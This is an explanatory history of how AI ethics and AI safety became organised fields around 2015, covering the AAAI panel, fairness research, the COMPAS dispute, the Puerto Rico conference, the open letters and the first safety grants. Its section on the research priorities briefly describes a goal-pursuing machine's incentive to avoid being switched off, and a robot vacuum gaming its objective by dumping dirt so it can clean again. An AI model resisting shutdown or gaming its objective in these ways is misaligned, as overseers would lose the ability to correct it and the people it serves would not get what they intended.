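# How AI ethics became an organised field: the initiatives founded around 2015 and what grew from them

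## AI ethics before 2015 and why it was organised then

AI ethics is research and advocacy on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Many researchers now use the term more narrowly, for work on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lack of accountability. AI safety is research on making AI systems, especially very capable future ones, do what people intend and not cause catastrophe. In 2014, a group of scientists and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute. The institute popularised another term, "beneficial AI", around a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The term means AI that is reliable and good for society, and it covers parts of both ethics and safety.

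AI ethics and AI safety were less sharply divided in 2015 than they are now. In 2014, a founder could still list privacy, unemployment and runaway superintelligence as topics for a single study. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes ethics and safety as separate camps with separate origins. AI safety grew from writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics grew from a longer tradition of studying how algorithms affect society. Both became formally organised from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems.

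### The field before 2014

Computer ethics is the oldest precursor of AI ethics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the social consequences of automatic machines around 1950, and the philosopher James Moor published a widely used definition of computer ethics in 1985. Some universities taught the subject for decades, but Green (2021) writes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that mainstream computer science largely ignored ethics until the later 2010s.

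Machine ethics is the study of whether a machine can itself reason or act morally. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published a book on such "artificial moral agents" with Oxford University Press in 2009 and kept a blog on the subject. Robot ethics is about the people who design and use robots, for instance in nursing or in war. Both were small academic specialities, and neither had funding or company support on the scale that came later.

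AI researchers themselves took up the subject in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) lists 25 members, nearly all of them computer scientists. One subgroup studied popular fears about the distant future. Another studied nearer-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and a third studied law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system causes an unforeseen loss. In February 2009 the panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

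Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on popular fears wanted researchers to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel still saw value in methods for verifying how complex systems behave, and in involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. Horvitz and Selman contrasted AI scientists, who openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing, with the biologists of 1975, who had faced a sudden new power.

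Philosophers were more worried, and they had begun to found institutes. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, mainly with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. By the institute's own account, the faculty it belonged to froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to the university's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. They announced the centre in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post.

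A different group of computer scientists was working on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and of ways to measure and reduce unjust differences. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which reached a conference in 2012, started from a newspaper report about a credit card company. The company used a tracking network's information on website visitors, including their approximate income and their shopping, to decide which cards to show them first. Dwork and colleagues proposed that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should receive similar treatment. In symbols, let d(x, y) measure how different persons x and y are for the task, and let M(x) be the probabilities with which the system gives x each possible outcome. The system is fair if

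D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Within that limit the company may choose whatever system suits it best. The rule also exposes a weakness in the simpler demand that every group should receive good outcomes at the same rate. A firm can meet that demand and still be unfair, for example by deliberately picking the least suitable members of a minority. The difficulty lies in d, because somebody has to decide which people count as alike. Dwork and colleagues thought a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

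The AAAI panel led to a standing body in 2014. Horvitz took a proposal to Stanford early that year, the university accepted it in June, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence began in December. A standing committee recruits a panel every five years to assess AI's effects on people and society. A slide in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) describes the study as endowed for as long as Stanford exists. The founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), sets out eighteen topics, including privacy, warfare, jobs, liability and loss of control. It also raises the use of machine learning to sway voters, four years before that became a scandal. Horvitz stayed close to the panel's view on superintelligence, writing that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." The committee expected to have several years to prepare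 its first report, but rapidly rising public interest shortened the schedule, and the report came out in September 2016.

### How far attention rose

The best measure of that interest also comes from Horvitz. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected all of the more than 3 million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant to AI and how optimistic the paragraph was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a set list it expressed.

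The newspaper's coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. The share of its articles that discussed AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009, Fast wrote in HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, but some worries grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and fear for jobs also rose sharply. Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed the same rise in fear of losing control when analysed with a classifier trained on the newspaper data.

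The findings about worries call for some caution. Only 231 mentions of losing control turned up in thirty years, so the yearly figures rest on small numbers. To avoid missing cases, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if even one of three workers ticked it. In a check on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs tagged this way did not express the concern. Requiring two votes removed the errors but lost 41% of the true cases. The charts also leave out algorithmic fairness, because the list of concerns had entries for killer robots, cyborgs and the singularity but none for discrimination or privacy.

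### Deep learning and the companies

Fast and Horvitz wrote that the cause of the 2009 upturn was unclear, but noted that it followed a revival of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights. The revival, known as deep learning, became hard to ignore in 2012, when a University of Toronto network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought the Toronto team's company in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

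In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk about five years after the Asilomar meeting, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had thought the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". For fifty years researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that some other system would handle perception, and such systems were now beginning to do so. He also cited commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field. This is one person's account, but Selman was well placed to give it because he had co-chaired the panel.

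The boom also gave researchers power over their employers. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argues that their campaigns succeeded partly because skilled people were scarce. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A company that depends on a few hundred people who are hard to replace has reason to listen when they ask for an ethics board or refuse to work on weapons.

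Companies also had their own reasons. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* quotes Horvitz on how fierce competition had become by 2016, and reports that research into social effects had fallen behind. Others saw the companies' efforts as an attempt to avoid government regulation. Quartz (2017) cited the lawyer Jacob Turner, who compared leaving AI regulation to Google and Facebook with letting tobacco companies regulate cigarettes. Green later applied the term "ethics washing" to the practice of using talk of ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding limits. A company can have both motives, and they cannot be distinguished by when an initiative was founded.

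### The warnings of 2014

In the summer of 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue its goals at humanity's expense, and that its makers might get only one chance to choose those goals well. In October Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

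Coverage had already been rising for five years, so these warnings cannot have started the rise. They were also not new in kind, since Bostrom had run an institute on such risks since 2005. As before, they came mostly from people outside AI research. Their reception within the field had changed, and deep learning explains that change better than the warnings themselves do. The warnings did shape what the public took the "ethics" of AI to mean. Fast and Horvitz found that concern about machines lacking ethics rose partly because of existential worries, citing a 2015 article on Musk's and Hawking's fear of machines without morality. The warnings also brought in a donor, Musk, who gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015.

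### "Machine Bias" and the argument over it

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published the best-known evidence that an algorithm in public use treated people unequally. ProPublica examined COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The score draws on 137 questions, none about race. Courts used such scores to set bail, and judges in some states saw them at sentencing. In Wisconsin a judge who had seen one man's scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

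ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the COMPAS risk scores given to over 7,000 defendants after their arrest in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 with records of who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had marked 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. After statistical adjustment for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind.

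Northpointe rejected the analysis. Its defenders pointed out that a given score meant much the same thing for black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own figures support this. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that predictions of reoffending came true for 59% of white and 63% of black defendants.

Both sides could be right, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved why within months. They wrote down three conditions. Calibration means that, in each group, 60% of the people with a score of 60% go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the negative class means that people who do not reoffend get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the positive class asks the same for people who do. The core of the proof takes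 a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, y the average score of those who do and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which gives x = (1 − y)·p/(1 − p).

The balance conditions require the same x and the same y in both groups. If p differs between the groups, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. When the rates differ and prediction is imperfect, at least one condition fails, whether a computer or a judge does the scoring. The rates differed in Broward County, where, judging by ProPublica's figures, about half of the black defendants and four in ten of the white defendants faced new charges.

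*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the rates of false alarms and missed cases, so the central finding stands. Whether that finding amounts to bias depends on which fairness condition a court should care about most. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one, and the choice cannot be made by mathematics.

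This was close to an ideal case for the young field because it had real defendants, public data and an open theoretical problem. It influenced the field in later years, but it came too late to explain why initiatives were founded in 2014 and 2015. A workshop series on fairness in machine learning had already started in December 2014.

### A crash, two votes and new money

Other events in 2016 had a similar effect. In May a driver in Florida died when a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry. It was the first known fatal crash of its kind in the United States, and a question about responsibility that had been discussed in classrooms now arose in a federal investigation. There is little evidence that the crash led to the founding of any particular initiative, and Green does not include it among the controversies behind the surge.

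Green gives more weight to politics. In 2016, the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election set off a long argument about false stories on social media. But two more of Green's main examples came to light only in 2018: Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook data, and Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Most of the new institutes were open by then, so those scandals help explain the staff protests and company principles of 2018 much more than the start of the field.

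Concern about AI led to organisations with staff because more money became available. The Oxford institute had depended on one main donor, and the Cambridge centre had opened without long-term funding. From 2015, people who had made fortunes in technology and large foundations gave much more. The entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation backed a fund for AI ethics in January 2017, and the MacArthur and Ford foundations began making grants. The donors were responding to deep learning and to the warnings, so their money sped up a movement that already had its ideas and many of its people.

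Belfield, Quartz and Green between them list most of the bodies that appeared from 2014 to 2018.

| Date | Body | Founders | Money or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Private donors, then $10 million from Elon Musk |
| December 2014 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning | Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt | Workshop at a research conference |
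| December 2014 | One Hundred Year Study on AI | Eric Horvitz | Permanent endowment at Stanford |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others | Over $1 billion in pledges from technology executives and companies |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley; mainly Open Philanthropy |
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Undisclosed sum from the founding companies |
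| October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Huw Price and colleagues at Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million |
| November 2016 | Algorithmic Justice League | Joy Buolamwini | Began at the MIT Media Lab |
| January 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Donors with Harvard and MIT centres | Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight Foundation and others |
| July 2017 | People and AI Research | Google | Google |
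| October 2017 | DeepMind Ethics & Society | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| November 2017 | AI Now Institute | Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker | New York University |
| November 2017 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | UK government | Public funds |
| February 2018 | Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery | The two societies |
| 2018 | Responsible Computer Science Challenge | Omidyar Network, Mozilla Foundation, Schmidt Futures, Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $3.5 million in awards to 2020 |

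## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letters of 2015

### The founding of the institute

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute: Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had worked together on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, dates the founding to March 2014 in its case studies (CFAR, 2017). The institute's own timeline, *Our history*, gives May, when the institute held a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

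At first the institute had volunteers but no staff. Krakovna coordinated them, often from a shared house in Boston called Citadel, where many residents were passionate about reducing existential risk. Other volunteers came from universities and from effective altruism groups, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Krakovna told CFAR that without this community the institute would probably not have taken the form it did, and the conference might not have happened. CFAR had a reason to stress the connection, because it published the case studies to show the effect of its own workshops, which four of the five founders had attended. But the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page also describes Krakovna coordinating the volunteers who ran the organisation at first.

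AI was only one of the institute's subjects at the start. The launch panel discussed personal genetics as well as AI, according to *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a report by CSER, Tallinn's Cambridge centre. The actor Alan Alda chaired the panel, and two of the five panellists were geneticists. The institute became known for AI through its first large project, a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015.

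### The meeting in San Juan

About 80 people attended, according to Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute (Conn (2015), in *2015*). Tallinn paid for the conference, and the Cambridge centre helped to organise it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme and organisers. The scientific committee had eleven members, including the three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had led the AAAI panel of 2009. Because the committee came largely from the field, the meeting was harder for AI researchers to ignore.

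The Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI*, covers about 75 participants. At least eleven worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. About twenty belonged to four organisations concerned with existential risk: the institute itself, the Oxford and Cambridge centres, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Academic computer scientists made up the largest remaining group. There were also economists, philosophers, investors, two law professors and Elon Musk. None of the biographies mentions research on discrimination by algorithms, although the first workshop on fairness in machine learning had taken place the month before.

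The programme had four main sessions of three hours each. On Saturday, economists and consultants discussed how to gain from automation without harming workers. On Sunday morning, researchers including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave machine goals and ethics until the afternoon, when Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Monday's session was on law, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. The programme gave the example of driverless cars, whose makers could face 16,000 lawsuits even if the cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States. On both full days, participants had more than two hours for small groups on the beach. Economics and law filled half of the main sessions, although the event is now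 described on the institute's website as an AI safety conference.

The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. They called this "Chatham House Rules", after the London policy institute. Their version was stricter than the original rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying the speaker.

The organisers said they kept the meeting private so that participants could speak candidly. Musk and Stephen Hawking had made headlines with their warnings only weeks earlier, and a doubt voiced by a DeepMind founder or by Google's chief lawyer would have done the same. But a private discussion could not reach researchers who had not attended, or persuade anyone to fund new work. Tegmark wanted the meeting to have practical results. He wrote in a short essay that year (Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*)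 that the interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". A public letter with a research agenda attached gave the participants something to act on without disclosing who had argued what.

Some of the discussion became public anyway. The institute later posted many speakers' slides, and less than two weeks after the event WIRED published McMillan's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), which reported on Musk's appearance. The secrecy still makes the mood of the meeting hard for historians to judge, because the descriptions of it come from people with a stake in it. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), a staff member recalled arriving ready for objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, and meeting "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Even in this enthusiastic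 account, the writer described agreement only about challenges in general and did not claim that everyone had come to share MIRI's fears.

### What the January letter asked for

The institute published the short letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended. The letter said that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that its benefits could be huge. It recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It did not ask for a law, a limit on research or any commitment from companies, and it did not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

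The detail is in the research priorities document that accompanied the letter, published later as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell of Berkeley is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Their short-term list begins with economics: which jobs machines will take over and when, whether policies such as a basic income would help, and what to measure if gross domestic product misses the harm. Under law and ethics they asked, for example, how a driverless car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and costly damage to property. For computer science they set out four problems:

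- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The difference between verification and validity is the most important idea in the document. A mathematical proof that a system is safe has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ,

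where φ stands for the designer's assumptions about the world and ψ for the formal requirements. Verification means proving this statement. A system with a flawless proof can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, which is a greater danger for a robot in a street than for ordinary software on a known machine. Or the requirements ψ may be wrong. Russell and his co-authors gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with instructions to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch a mistake of this kind, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

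The long-term list applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself, because a powerful formal system cannot easily certify another one as strong as itself, a limit related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Validity becomes the problem of giving a machine human values that nobody can write down in full. One proposal was for the machine to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The security heading includes research on "containers" for systems that might misbehave. The control heading covers a problem that AI safety researchers still study, which is that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A system without this tendency is called "corrigible".

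Russell and colleagues argued that the probability of such machines only had to be more than negligible to justify early research, just as a modest chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They did not try to show that the machines were coming soon. To warn against confident denial, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance comparison is only partly convincing, because an insurer pays after a fire, whereas early research helps only if its results apply to machines that nobody has yet built. The document lists problems that researchers could start on, which is some evidence that the results would apply, but far from proof.

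The document also has gaps. It does not cover algorithmic discrimination, even though Dwork and colleagues had published their definition of fairness more than three years before. The nearest passage is a remark that automation may widen income gaps along lines of race, class and gender. Privacy gets one paragraph. The document lists questions about which government policies deserve study and how to judge them, but recommends no policies. It has no procedure for deciding what counts as beneficial, or who should decide.

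### How 70 signatures became 8,000

The vague wording helped to attract signatures. An engineer who tests aircraft software, an economist who studies unemployment and a philosopher who fears extinction could all want AI to be "robust and beneficial". Yudkowsky, who thought AI might exterminate humanity, signed the letter, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had argued publicly in December 2014 that it would not. Etzioni already had an interest in safety. The priorities document quotes a paper he co-wrote in 1994 on why society would reject autonomous software agents that lacked credible safeguards.

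The letter had just over 70 signatures at its release, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and more than 1,000 by the time CIO published *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. That winter the AAAI's magazine printed the letter in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with an editor's note reporting nearly 7,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives more than 8,000 in its text and 11,251 on its counter.

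The early signatories matter more than the later total. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known researchers in deep learning, as well as all three founders of DeepMind and the heads of several scientific societies. The thousands who signed later were a more mixed group, which the magazine's editor said included computer scientists, students, artists, filmmakers and futurists.

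According to the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories (2016), every published name went through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member or volunteer. The institute marked a name as "verified" only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration. These checks make it likely that the people listed did sign. A signature on this letter shows that someone thought the subject respectable and wanted more research on it, but not which risks they had in mind, how likely they thought those risks were, or whether they meant to change their own work. Signing also required little commitment, since the letter called for research that many of the signers would have been glad to do themselves.

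### Did the conference change minds?

Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed the letter. The published names roughly support her claim about the signatures. Of the 79 people named in the conference's group photograph, 64 are among the early signatories listed in the AAAI's magazine. The missing names include Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Google's Kent Walker, though either may have signed later.

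The first half of the claim depends on what "safety" means. If it means keeping very capable AI under control, the claim is plausible, since MIRI estimated that fewer than five people worldwide were working on that full-time in mid-2014. If it means making software reliable, researchers had worked on it for decades, and the priorities document cites many of their papers. The letter used the broad meaning, so researchers could sign it without changing their minds. Around a quarter of the participants came from organisations dedicated to such risks, and others had accepted an invitation to discuss them. Nobody surveyed the participants' views before and after the conference.

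Later in January, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales also ran a workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI's annual conference, and he must have planned it well before the San Juan meeting. Still, the San Juan meeting probably sped up the field's growth. It brought company founders and critics of their ambitions together for three days. It produced a list of problems that a doctoral student could take up, and Musk's gift paid for research on them. By July, MIRI reported, the two main machine learning conferences were planning their first sessions on AI safety. The report predicted that some people would come to see San Juan as the birthplace of alignment research, the branch of AI safety concerned with giving AI the right goals. That gives one meeting too much credit, since much of the agenda came from earlier work, but the meeting did give the subject a standing among AI researchers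 that it had lacked.

### The objection that it was too early

Several prominent researchers thought the fears premature. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some critics called the research agenda "anti-AI", a charge that Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest" in their conclusion. They answered that AI researchers had a duty to make sure their work had good effects. They also quoted the AAAI panel's overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

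People on both sides of the argument thought human-level AI was a long way off. A post supporting the letter on the website of CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, put it "decades away, or possibly even centuries". Its author thought people would need all that time to prepare, while Ng thought the distance was a reason to work on something else. They disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on a machine whose design was unknown. The answer mattered only for the long-term half of the agenda, because short-term work such as proofs about driverless cars or rules on liability would be useful even if human-level AI never came. Progress since 2015 has been much faster than the Cambridge post assumed, which favours those who wanted to start early but does not show that they chose the right problems.

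McMillan raised a different objection in his report for WIRED, arguing that AI already in products posed "more immediate threats" than the apocalypse that worried Musk and Hawking. This criticism was compatible with the letter, whose agenda covered jobs and privacy. Most of the press coverage left those topics out, and newspapers put Hawking's and Musk's names in their headlines.

### The letter against autonomous weapons

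Soon after the January letter, Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist who had helped to organise the conference, led a letter from economists and business leaders on AI's effects on the economy, with specific policy proposals. In July 2015 the institute published its own letter, calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Russell and Walsh presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires.

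The priorities document had only asked whether a ban on autonomous weapons was practical and whether "autonomy" could be defined precisely enough to write one. Six months later, the signers of an open letter called for a ban. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so an arms race would make them cheap and put them within reach of terrorists and dictators. This request is easier to judge than a call for research, because governments either agree to a ban or do not, and an AI researcher who wanted to build such weapons could not sign in good faith.

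According to Conn, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed the letter by the end of the year. Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig and Etzioni, who had all signed the January letter, also signed this one, as did six past presidents of the AAAI. Their signatures are better evidence of a shared view than those on the January letter, because the signers knew exactly what they were endorsing. But the demand was aimed at governments, and few of the signers' employers sold weapons.

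The letter added to an existing campaign. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in a 2012 report, and diplomats had begun discussing the weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. The Future of Life Institute continued campaigning for the next decade, according to its timeline. In November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small killer drones, which campaigners screened at the Geneva talks that month. The institute counts over 100 million views across several channels. In June 2018 it published a pledge against letting machines decide whether to kill people, which more than 5,000 individuals and organisations have signed. Tallinn gave the opening speech at a conference on the weapons in Vienna in April 2024. In September 2026 the institute co-sponsored a forum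 in New York with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin that November.

On 21 November 2026, negotiators in Geneva agreed to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the result as a step forward, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as a failure. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". More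 than eleven years after the letter, its signers have a promise of new rules but no ban. The convention works by consensus, so any of the large arms producers can block a treaty, and many of the countries that support binding rules make few such weapons.

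## The first grants competition for AI safety research, 2015

Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million on 15 January 2015, four days after the institute published its letter on robust and beneficial AI. He gave the letter as his reason in the announcement, which appears in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015): "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk had spoken at the San Juan conference and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre that helped organise it, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed the gift.

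The institute used the money to fund a request for proposals, an open call for researchers to compete for grants on a stated subject. Academics were used to such calls from government agencies, but nobody had issued one for AI safety.

### The call for proposals

The call for proposals came out on 22 January and offered about $6 million of Musk's $10 million, for work lasting up to three years. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams, and centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for a new research centre on AI policy. The institute expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education.

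Applicants had to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants, explained the difference by comparing AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and a safety engineer makes sure it does not blow up. The institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. It wanted projects too speculative or long-term for ordinary funders, such as the US National Science Foundation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

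Applicants needed no academic credentials. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) said the institute would neither fund nor renew mainstream research projects that applicants had repackaged to suit the call. It called this "fishing for money". The rule was hard to apply because the list of suitable topics included verification and security, and an expert in either could apply in good faith without changing the direction of their research.

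### Two rounds of review

Nearly 300 applicants sent in short summaries by 1 March. They asked for $105 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), more than 17 times the sum on offer. Outside experts, mostly professors of AI, law and economics, screened the summaries. The institute then invited the best applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. More experts reviewed these, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards.

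By then Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had become a second funder. It had made AI risk a priority in March 2015. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who advised the organisation. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and around May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the final sum was $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

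The prospect of this money gave Open Philanthropy a say in the competition before it had committed to a grant. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that they would not have done so without his support. Four of the ten won grants.

The institute announced 37 awards on 1 July, so about 12% of applicants succeeded. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant came to $7.186 million, or about $194,000 per award. The awards listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million, or $181,000 each, but one award of $1.5 million raises that average, and the median was $125,000. The institute's published totals also differ, with $7.1 million in the annual report and $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

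Many of the projects ran for three years and received an average of around $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was surprised that this was so low, since it expected a single graduate student to cost more. One of the smallest awards, $49,310, went to Katja Grace of MIRI for AI Impacts, a project on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. Grace calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that this and a smaller grant from Oxford would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016.

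### How the rules shaped the awards

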